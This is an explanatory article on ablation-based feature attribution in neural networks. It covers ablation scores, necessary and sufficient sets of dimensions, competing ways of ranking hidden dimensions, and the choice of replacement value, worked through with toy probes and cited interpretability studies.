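# Ablation-based feature attribution in neural networks: zeroing inputs at inference, minimal sufficient sets and greedy pruning

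## What it means to remove part of a network

Ablation-based feature attribution measures how much one part of a trained neural network matters. Researchers remove the part, run the network again, and record how far the result changes. They use this method to find out which of the thousands of numbers inside a network a given result depends on, and how few of those numbers are enough to preserve it. The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal of tissue.

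A neural network processes numbers in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored constants called weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, or "frozen", while the lists between layers change with every input. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, is the layer's *hidden state*. Each number in it is one *dimension*, which many papers call a neuron. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) modifies a 27-billion-parameter language model so that hidden states flow from one token to the next. Each layer's hidden state in that model has 5,376 dimensions.

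Researchers can't tell by inspection what the 5,376 numbers in the hidden state encode, so they train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label from the hidden state. One of Aviss's probes uses the hidden state at the first generated token to predict whether the model's eventual answer will survive or break under additional computation. Training a probe changes only the probe's own weights. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each dimension by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The later layers of the network also compute something from the hidden state, and the term *readout* covers both these layers and the probe.

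### The ablation score

Ablating a dimension means replacing its value with one that carries no information about the current input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes this precise by requiring that the replacement be statistically independent of the input and that the rest of the model stay unchanged. The examples below replace values with zero, which is the simplest choice but not always harmless.

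The ablation score of dimension $i$ is then the performance with everything present minus the performance with dimension $i$ ablated:

$$s_i = P(\text{all dimensions}) - P(\text{dimension } i \text{ ablated})$$

A positive score means the readout did worse without the dimension, and a negative score means it did better. Papers that measure error or loss instead of performance subtract in the opposite order, so a large score still means an important dimension.

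"Performance" can mean accuracy on the correct labels or the probability that the readout gives to the correct label. Li and Janson instead compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's output. This choice can change the sign of a dimension's score. If a dimension causes a mistake, removing it raises accuracy, so its score on accuracy is negative. But removing it also moves the output away from the intact model's, so it is important by Li and Janson's measure.

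One example is a three-input linear probe that predicts "+" when $2h_1 + h_2 + 3h_3$ is above zero and "−" otherwise. Four test inputs are enough to compute every score.

| Input | Label | $h_1,\ h_2,\ h_3$ | Full sum | Without $h_1$ | Without $h_2$ | Without $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | 2, 1, 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| B | + | −1, 3, 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | −1.7 (wrong) | 1.0 |
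| C | − | −2, 1, −0.1 | −3.3 | 0.7 (wrong) | −4.3 | −3.0 |
| D | − | 1, −3, 0.1 | −0.7 | −2.7 | 2.3 (wrong) | −1.0 |
| Accuracy | | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ablation score | | | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The scores are in the reverse order of the weights. Dimension 3 has the largest weight, but its values stay close to zero, so it never shifts the sum by more than 0.3 and never changes a prediction. A finer measure than accuracy would still detect that small shift.

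The scores for individual dimensions also don't sum to the effect of ablating them together. Ablating dimension 2 alone lowers accuracy by half, but ablating dimensions 1 and 2 together lowers it by only a quarter. With only dimension 2 ablated, dimension 1 pushes input B to the wrong side. Ablating dimension 1 as well removes that push, and the tiny contribution of dimension 3 is then enough to get B right. Since this happens with three inputs, there is little reason to expect the scores to be additive with 5,376.

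### Where the method comes from

Physiologists studied brains by removing parts of them long before anyone did this with neural networks. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre Flourens of France made lesions in the brains of animals, and Cuvier reported the findings to the Académie des Sciences in 1822, as *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* recounts. Animals lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum, and motor function and judgment without the cerebrum. According to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread diffusely over the cerebrum. Paul Broca found evidence against this view. In 1861 he described a man who could no longer speak fluently but still understood speech, and after the man died, Broca found damage in one region of his frontal lobe. *Person, Population, Mechanism* adds that Broca later found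 similar damage in eight other patients.

In *Skeletonization*, from the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit in a neural network as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to make networks smaller, and had noticed that large weights don't reliably show which units are needed, because the effects of several large weights can cancel and a unit whose activity hardly varies can be replaced by a constant. In one of their tests, only the first of four inputs was needed for perfect performance. Training still gave the second and third inputs sizeable weights (1.23 and 0.83, against 3.15 for the first), but their relevance was close to zero. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the same idea to single weights and deleted about 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters of a digit recogniser with almost no loss after retraining.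 In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) removed parts of the input instead. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the picture, the most probable label changed to "tennis ball". In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) worked with language, setting single dimensions of word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) to zero in an already trained model. Their score, which is nearly the same as today's ablation score, was the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, measured without retraining.

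### Needed and sufficient

A lesion tests whether the damaged part is needed. To test whether the part is enough by itself, a researcher keeps it and removes everything else. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) defines both tests for attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. A group of heads is necessary if ablating only that group lowers performance, and sufficient if ablating all the other heads leaves performance unchanged.

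Two very small readouts show how much the answers can differ. Their inputs $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the formula $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$ for an OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is an AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Both inputs start at 1, and ablating an input sets it to zero.

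| Readout | Nothing ablated | One input ablated | Both ablated | Is either input needed? | Is either input sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

With two inputs, ablating $y$ is the same experiment as keeping only $x$, so it tests both whether $y$ is needed and whether $x$ is sufficient. In general, a set of dimensions is sufficient exactly when all the others can be removed *together* without loss. Scores from removing one dimension at a time can't establish that. In the OR example, both inputs score zero, but removing both loses the output entirely.

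A simple readout is enough for this. A linear probe with two weights of 1 computes OR if its threshold is 0.5 and AND if its threshold is 1.5.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend the point to whole networks of such gates. In their analysis, the smallest set of connections that reproduces a network's behaviour contains every input to each AND but only one input to each OR. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every input to each OR but only one to each AND. Which connections count as important therefore depends on the test, and in the sufficient set the choice between the two inputs of an OR is arbitrary. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a practical consequence in a toy transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with one OR, where none of the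 three search methods studied identified both inputs.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network that was evolved by an algorithm, rather than designed by hand, to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Removing neuron 0, along with all 11 of its connections, made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. They then removed many different combinations and averaged each neuron's contribution across them (its Shapley value, a measure from game theory). By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential. The network was small and not very good at the game, but if anything, that makes the failure of single lesions more worrying for large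 networks.

Brain researchers had already met a similar problem. They took lesions to reveal which regions are necessary for a behaviour and brain imaging to reveal which are sufficient. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes their hope that combining the two methods would identify regions that are both. They later found that different systems in the brain can produce the same behaviour, just as either input can make an OR true. Some behaviours may therefore have no region that is both necessary and sufficient.

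### Three questions that one score can't answer together

An ablation score describes a readout on a set of inputs. It is tempting to take the score of a probe's input as a fact about the hidden state, or about the network, but these are separate questions:

- What does this trained probe rely on?
- What information does the hidden state contain?
- What does the network itself use?

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example that distinguishes what a probe relies on, what information remains after ablation, and what the network uses. Let the hidden state hold the same label twice, $h = (y, y)$, and suppose training happened to produce a probe that reads only the first copy. Setting that copy to zero makes the probe fail, so the probe did rely on it. The label is still available, because a new probe trained on $(0, y)$ recovers it from the second copy at no loss. The network's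 output collapses if the later layers read the first copy but survives if they read the second, and the original probe's ablation score is the same in both cases.

Real hidden states and word vectors hold such duplicates too. Li and colleagues found that dimension 31 of the 50-dimensional GloVe word vectors dominated the importance scores on almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant, and when they removed both and retrained, performance did not drop. Dimension 31's high score accurately described the first trained model but would have been a bad guide to where the useful information was. The same limit applies to Aviss's reduction of 5,376 dimensions to 107. It zeroes the inputs of a frozen probe, so it measures which dimensions that probe relies on, and a retrained probe might manage with others.

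Determining what a network uses is harder than determining what it encodes. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opener. Probes could read the nesting depth from the hidden state, but removing the combination of dimensions that carried depth for the probe did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. They concluded that the network encodes depth but does not need it for its predictions.

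Jiang disputes inferences of this form. A drop near zero is evidence that the network doesn't need depth only if the ablation removed depth. In Jiang's own bracket-counting transformer it did not, since a new probe read depth from the first layer with an accuracy of 1.000 both before and after the ablation. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the quantities that decide where attention goes, and found that the depth and distance directions take part in forming the crucial link. Their experiment shows that the network needs the attention link and can do without the particular combination of dimensions their depth probe found, but it leaves open whether the network can do without depth.

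## How hidden dimensions are ranked

A hidden state with 5,376 dimensions has about $10^{1618}$ subsets, too many to ablate one by one to find out which dimensions matter. Researchers instead rank the dimensions by an importance score. Several such scores exist, and the same dimension can rank first under one and last under another.

### Seven scores

In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the value of dimension $i$, $w_i$ is its weight in a linear probe, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. $L$ is the loss, which is low when the readout gives the correct label a high probability. $P(S)$ is the performance when only the dimensions in the set $S$ are present.

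| Score | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute probe weight | $\lvert w_i\rvert$ | Nothing beyond training the probe |
| Summed weight products in a two-layer probe | $\sum_j \lvert W_{ji}\rvert\,\lvert v_j\rvert$ | Nothing beyond training the probe |
| Mean absolute activation times weight | $\mathrm{mean}(\lvert h_i\rvert)\cdot\lvert w_i\rvert$ | One pass over the data |
| Difference between class means | $\lvert \mathrm{mean}_{+}(h_i)-\mathrm{mean}_{-}(h_i)\rvert$ | One pass over the data, no probe |
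| Loss after ablating one dimension | $L(i\text{ ablated})-L$ | One extra run per dimension |
| Gradient approximation to that loss | $\mathrm{mean}\left(\lvert h_i\,\partial L/\partial h_i\rvert\right)$ | One forward and one backward run for all dimensions |
| Shapley value | $\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{\lvert S\rvert!\,(d-\lvert S\rvert-1)!}{d!}\left[P(S\cup\{i\})-P(S)\right]$ | $2^d$ runs, or fewer with sampling |

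The absolute weight is the score that takes the least computation, but it depends on the dimension's scale, because a dimension with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Weights also become arbitrary when two dimensions rise and fall together, since training can put the weight on either one or split it between them.

A two-layer probe has no single weight for a dimension. Its first layer passes dimension $i$ to several hidden units with weights $W_{ji}$, and its second layer multiplies each unit's output by $v_j$. The score multiplies the absolute weights along each route and adds up the products. Because it uses absolute values, a dimension that reaches the output by two routes with products of +1 and −1 scores 2, even though its effects cancel whenever both units are active. The score also counts routes through units that never become active.

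Multiplying the weight by the mean absolute activation removes the dependence on scale. *NEAT* (2025), a paper on finding the neurons behind particular concepts in language models, includes a version of this score as one of its baselines, multiplying the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. But a dimension that always has the same large value gets a high score, even though it can't help distinguish inputs.

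The difference between class means can be calculated without a probe. It depends on each dimension's scale, so *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) divides it by the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of values within the two classes. This gives Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size. Neither the raw difference nor Cohen's $d$ can detect dimensions that matter only in combination. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each +1 or −1 equally often, and the label is "+" exactly when they are equal. Each dimension then has the same mean in both classes and scores zero, but together they determine the label. Since the calculation involves no readout, a high score also can't show that any readout uses the dimension.

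Measuring how much the loss rises when each dimension is ablated takes little compute for a probe. When the readout is the rest of the network, each dimension needs its own run, so a full ranking in Aviss's model takes 5,376 extra runs per input for one layer and 333,312 for all 62 layers.

Single ablation also misses dimensions that can substitute for each other, like the two inputs of an OR. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that make it favour words starting with a vowel after "an". The neurons are spread over the feedforward parts of six layers. Shilov and colleagues ablated almost all the other feedforward neurons in those layers, then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero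 when the model's next-token predictions stay the same. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present and 4.56 with none. Removing any single neuron left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so single ablation would rank all six as unimportant.

The gradient $\partial L/\partial h_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $h_i$. The gradient score multiplies this rate by $h_i$ to estimate the effect of moving $h_i$ to zero, assuming the rate stays constant. The estimate is inaccurate where the loss curve bends. Suppose one dimension contributes 6 to the sum of a logistic probe and everything else contributes nothing. The probe then gives its answer a probability of 99.8%. The loss curve is almost flat there, so the gradient score is only 0.015, but zeroing the dimension lowers the probability to 50% and raises the loss by 0.69.

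The Shapley value averages a dimension's effect over all subsets of the other dimensions, including those in which its substitutes are absent. Each input of the earlier OR therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.5 instead of 0. Each input of the AND also gets 0.5, so the score is the same whether one input is sufficient or both are needed. Computing the exact value requires a run for every subset. Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 subsets of six neurons, but 20 neurons have more than a million.

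### Three dimensions, three winners

These scores can disagree widely. For example, a linear probe might compute $10h_1 + h_2 + 0.1h_3 - 5$ and predict "+" when the result is above zero.

| Input | Label | $h_1,\ h_2,\ h_3$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | 0.1, 5, 20 | 3 |
| B | + | 0.3, 5, −10 | 2 |
| C | − | −0.1, 5, −20 | −3 |
| D | − | −0.3, 5, 10 | −2 |

The probe gets all four inputs right. In the table of scores, the last three rows use the average logistic loss, and a removed dimension has the value zero.

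| Score | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Mean absolute activation times weight | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Difference between class means | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 2.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Loss after ablating one dimension | 0.63 | 1.21 | 0.09 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Gradient approximation | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 2, 1, 3 |
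| Shapley value | 0.78 | 1.49 | 0.15 | 2, 1, 3 |

Each dimension ranks first on at least one score. Dimension 3 ranks first on class means only because its values are large. Its spread within each class is even larger, so it falls behind dimension 1 on Cohen's $d$, which corrects for that spread.

Scale alone can change how the dimensions rank. Multiplying the values of dimension 1 by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves the probe's predictions exactly the same. But the absolute weight of dimension 1 falls from 10 to 0.1, which ties it with dimension 3. The difference between its class means rises from 0.4 to 40, which ranks it first by that score. The other five scores stay the same. Researchers can avoid the problem by rescaling every dimension to the same spread before they train the probe.

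Dimension 2 is always 5, so it carries no information about the label, yet it ranks first on four scores. The probe subtracts a constant 5 to offset it, and zeroing the dimension leaves that subtraction in place, which pushes A and B below zero. The high score therefore reflects only the frozen probe's dependence on that constant value. Replacing the dimension with its average value instead of zero would change nothing, so its ablation score would be 0.

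### Ranking by probe weights

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked dimensions by absolute probe weight in networks that translate text or predict the next word. They trained a linear probe to predict a tag for each word, such as its part of speech, by minimising

$$-\sum_n \log P_\theta(\text{correct tag of word } n) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

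where $\theta$ stands for the probe's weights. The penalty on absolute weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$, pushes many of them to zero, so that a few dimensions stand out. By itself it tends to keep one dimension from a correlated group and drop the rest. The penalty on squared weights, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$, works against this by spreading the weight over the group. How many dimensions look important therefore depends partly on $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Dalvi and colleagues set both to 0.00001, which lowered the accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%.

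For a single tag, dimensions are ranked by the absolute value of their weights. To rank dimensions for a whole set of tags, Dalvi and colleagues took the largest weights for each tag until those weights made up a small percentage of the tag's total, and put the corresponding dimensions at the top. They then raised the percentage step by step, adding the newly included dimensions to the ranking each time.

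The ranking was tested by zeroing all but the top or bottom tenth of the dimensions and leaving the probe frozen. For English parts of speech in the translation network, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8% when only the top tenth was kept, and to 15.8% when only the bottom tenth was kept. Accuracy was much higher with the top tenth than with the bottom tenth on every task, so the ranking is clearly informative, but the top tenth was far from sufficient for the frozen probe.

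Dalvi and colleagues' results also suggest that the dimensions most useful to a probe are not the ones most important to the network. They trained several networks on the same task with different data and starting weights, and ranked each dimension by its strongest correlation with any dimension in another network. Ablating the top 50 dimensions by this measure, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU (a standard score for translation quality) by 15 to 20 points, while ablating the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Ablating dimensions in the order given by the part-of-speech probe did less damage than ablating them in order of correlation.

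### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspected that ranking dimensions by weight is fragile, because weights depend on correlations between dimensions, the variance of each dimension and the penalty used in training. They preferred to rank dimensions by performance, and looked for the set of at most $k$ dimensions that gives the correct labels the highest probability on held-out data.

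Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. The usual substitute is a greedy search, which starts with no dimensions and repeatedly adds the one that helps most. Even this is slow with an ordinary probe, because each candidate set needs its own trained probe. BERT, an early transformer model for text, has 768 dimensions per layer, so the first step takes 768 probes, the second takes 767, and choosing 50 dimensions takes about 37,000.

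Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got round this by assuming that the hidden states for each label $v$ follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. To get the distribution for a subset $C$, one simply deletes the entries that belong to the other dimensions. The probability of label $v$ is then

$$p(v\mid h_C)\ \propto\ p(v)\;\mathcal N\!\left(h_C;\ \mu_{v,C},\ \Sigma_{v,C}\right)$$

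Once the probe is fitted, it can score any subset of hidden dimensions without further training. The search ranks dimensions by the order in which it adds them. A near-copy of a dimension already in the set adds little, so it comes late. In a ranking by weight, the two copies would be close together, because a penalty on squared weights would give them similar weights.

Across 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions were enough to capture most of what the probe could extract about a grammatical attribute such as tense or number. For fastText, an older set of word vectors, about 10 were enough.

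*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) notes that the method assumes that activations are Gaussian and that greedy selection works. Both assumptions can fail. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText dimensions that are informative about grammatical number in Portuguese, but their probe did not favour them because their values aren't Gaussian. A greedy search can also overlook a decisive pair of dimensions if neither is useful alone. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) offers another kind of probe that needs training only once for all subsets, but it still relies on greedy selection.

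### Good rankings and good classifiers

Both groups tested their ranking with the same kind of probe that had produced it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) objected that the resulting accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe as a classifier. They separated the two by giving each probe the other's ranking.

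They worked with M-BERT and XLM-R, two language models trained on many languages, both with 768 dimensions per layer. Nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers (2, 7 and 12) gave 156 usable combinations for each model. They compared three rankings:

- Linear: the mean absolute weight of each dimension in a linear probe. They dropped Dalvi and colleagues' step-by-step procedure because it gave every label the same number of places, whether or not that label had so many important dimensions.
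- Gaussian: the greedy selection of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.
- Probeless: the difference between class means, summed over all pairs of labels.

The comparison covered seven rankings: three original rankings, their reverses and a random one. For each ranking, a linear and a Gaussian classifier were trained on the top $k$ dimensions, with $k$ up to 150.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking, whichever classifier each one used. In the rest, the classifier mattered more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random dimensions, or even with those at the bottom of a ranking, than the linear classifier did with the top of its own ranking, and sometimes the reverse was true.

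Memorisation explains much of the Gaussian classifier's advantage. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and trained the classifiers to predict it, which is possible only by recognising the word. The Gaussian classifier was better at this relative to its accuracy on the real task. Memorisation helps most with parts of speech, because a classifier that recognises the word "the" doesn't need general information about determiners. Many different groups of dimensions are probably enough to identify such a common word, so a bad ranking lowers accuracy only slightly. The Gaussian classifier won with bad rankings in most of the part-of-speech combinations.

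For some attributes, few or none of the informative dimensions are Gaussian. The classifier then fits the wrong distribution, and adding dimensions can lower its accuracy, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common label.

A fair comparison of rankings uses the same classifier for each. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of dimensions, but less accurate for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third. The Gaussian ranking may lose its advantage because it is built by greedy selection, which tries every possible set of one dimension but a shrinking share of the possible sets as they grow.

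The three rankings partly agreed. Their top 100 dimensions overlapped more than random lists would in every combination. Two random lists of 100 dimensions out of 768 share 13 on average, and three share fewer than 2. Probeless was the most consistent across languages, with 70 dimensions in common between its top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and in French. The Gaussian ranking was rarely as consistent, which may be a weakness in models that share dimensions between languages.

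### Encoded and used information

When a classifier predicts an attribute accurately from a set of hidden dimensions, this shows that the dimensions encode the attribute. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model also uses those dimensions. Working in English, Spanish and French, they changed the top-ranked dimensions inside the models, ran the later layers, and looked at the output word.

In most combinations, zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the output. When errors appeared, the new words were mostly common ones such as "and", and later nonsensical punctuation. The order of ablation made no clear difference, and the reversed rankings sometimes did better than the originals.

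They then tried moving the values towards another label instead of removing them. To change the tense of a word from $z$ to $z'$, they added to each selected dimension a multiple of the difference between its means for the two tenses:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\left(\mathrm{mean}_{z'}(h_i)-\mathrm{mean}_{z}(h_i)\right)$$

The multiplier $\alpha_i$ fell from 8 for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the last. A change counted as successful if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 dimensions of the Probeless ranking succeeded for 37% of the words and caused errors of any kind for 49%. Zeroing the same dimensions succeeded for none of the words and caused errors for 1%.

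The table gives the success rates in layer 12 of M-BERT at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped improving them. The number of dimensions shifted is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless did best in most combinations for M-BERT and in most for three single-language models. In XLM-R, Linear was about as good. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best at picking small sets for a classifier, was usually last. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that Probeless selects more of the dimensions the model uses.

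Their general conclusion is better supported than their verdict on Probeless. The intervention shifts each dimension in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless ranks dimensions by that same difference. Probeless therefore tends to produce the largest shifts for a given number of dimensions, and some of its advantage comes from the design of the test. Linear may benefit too, since its top dimensions usually overlapped most with those of Probeless.

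### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on larger models has turned to gradients, which give every neuron a score in two runs. Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores on Llama-3.1-8B with about a million prompts. For each prompt, they used each score to select the top five neurons in each layer. They grouped neurons that the same score repeatedly ranked in the top five together, then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the model's prediction and if the prediction stayed the same when they kept the group but removed the other feedforward neurons in the layers concerned. In the second test, they also kept a few neurons that rank among the top neurons for more than 20% of prompts. Coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one group passed.

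| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient, for the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient, for the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient, for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the outgoing weight vector | 2.74% |
| Activation only | 2.72% |
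| Standardised activation only | 2.53% |
| Groups from the best score, with members shuffled within each layer | 2.91% |

Scores without a gradient did slightly worse than shuffled groups, and multiplying the activation by the outgoing weights hardly helped. A neuron can be very active and have large weights without affecting a particular prediction, and only the gradient reflects this. The gradient alone was not enough either. The choice of output to differentiate mattered much less.

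The comparison measures only how well a score finds groups that work together across prompts, and even the best score left 90% of the prompts unexplained. It also leaves out single ablation and the Shapley value. As a separate check, Shilov and colleagues looked in layer 18 for neurons that earlier research had linked to arithmetic. The top 40 neurons by activation times gradient included 17 of the 28 known for addition and 14 of the 15 known for calculations with weekdays.

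Different methods can favor the same layers but pick mostly different neurons within them. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method for finding neurons tied to particular languages with an earlier one, LAPE, in Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods find most of these neurons in the early and late layers. In the first six layers, LAPE picked 199 neurons and the new method picked 143, but the two lists share only 45, just one of them in the first layer. Some of the difference could arise because the methods pick different members of interchangeable groups, but overlap counts can't establish that. A single method's ranking can also change from one training run to the next.

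A readout still doesn't always need the dimensions that rank highest. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained linear probes to tell AI-written text from human text, using all 9,216 dimensions of BERT's 12 layers. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights consistently selected between 45 and 62 dimensions, depending on which AI model had written the text. Probes that used only those dimensions were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes that used all 9,216. But when they replaced these top-ranked dimensions with their average values, the full probe stayed largely accurate.

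They also copied the selected values from AI-written texts into the hidden states of human-written ones. This changed the probe's prediction to "AI" 10 to 16 times as often as copying the same number of random dimensions. They take this as evidence that the selected dimensions are sufficient to drive the probe's predictions. However, the prediction changed for only 1.1% to 8.2% of the human texts. For the rest, the other 9,000 or so dimensions were enough to keep it the same.

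## What to put in place of a removed value

A network can't run with a gap in its hidden state, because the next computation multiplies whatever number it finds in each position by a weight. Anyone who ablates a dimension therefore has to supply a replacement, and the choice can decide whether the dimension looks important, as it did for the constant dimension in the earlier ranking example. A simpler linear probe with the same problem computes

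$$2x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 10$$

and predicts "+" when the result is above zero. The value of $x_1$ is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and it gives the label. The value of $x_2$ is always 20, so the second term cancels the −10, the result is +2 or −2, and every prediction is right.

$x_2$ carries no information, but zeroing it turns the results into −8 and −12, so the probe predicts "−" every time and accuracy falls by half. Replacing $x_2$ with its mean, 20, leaves the results unchanged.

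*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a value into its mean over some reference data and its deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, the only part that varies between inputs.

### Five replacements

In the formulas below, $h_i(x)$ is the value of dimension $i$ on the current input $x$, and $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the same data. $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x,a)$ is its output when dimension $i$ is set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart two outputs are.

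| Method | Value put in place of $h_i(x)$ |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[h_i(X')]$ |
| Resample | $h_i(X')$ |
| Counterfactual | $h_i(\pi(x))$ |
| Optimal constant | $a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,L\big(M(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$ |

To make the counterfactual input $\pi(x)$, the researcher copies $x$ and changes only the part that matters for the task, such as the names in a sentence. This works well only if the words in the two sentences line up by position. As Li and Janson point out, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word along by one position, so the values for "a" end up where those for "city" should be. A counterfactual value also depends on the current input, so it can still carry information about that input. Li and Janson therefore call this a partial ablation and the other four total ablations.

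The next table shows the results of applying all five methods to the example probe. The gap is the average KL divergence between the probe's original probabilities and those after the replacement, assuming the probe converts its output to a probability with the logistic function. The counterfactual input is one with the opposite label.

| Method | Replacement for $x_1$ | Gap | Replacement for $x_2$ | Gap |
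|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 3.87 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.33 | 20 | 0 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 at random | 0.76 | 20 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | $-x_1$ | 1.52 | 20 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 0.33 | 20 | 0 |

With zero ablation, the dimension that carries no information looks about twelve times as important as the one that determines the label.

### When zero is a reasonable choice

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because there is no general reason to expect it to be neutral for a model. There is a reason when a feature counts how often a word occurs in a text, since zero then means that the word is absent, and the training data for a readout of such counts includes many zeros. There is also a reason when researchers subtract each dimension's mean before they train a probe, since zero is then the mean.

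Some language models, including Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, already have mean activations close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in grammatical accuracy that zero and mean ablation cause. In these models, the two sets of drops had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose mean activations are often far from zero.

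Training can also make zero a neutral value. Dropout sets random dimensions to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them, and Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then measures the loss of information accurately. But dropout encourages a network to spread the same computation over many dimensions, which makes it harder to find the few that matter. Retraining a network with dropout also produces a different network from the one under study.

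Finally, some researchers only want to know what happens when they switch a component off. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation for this purpose and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the component switched on.

### Deleting information and inserting it

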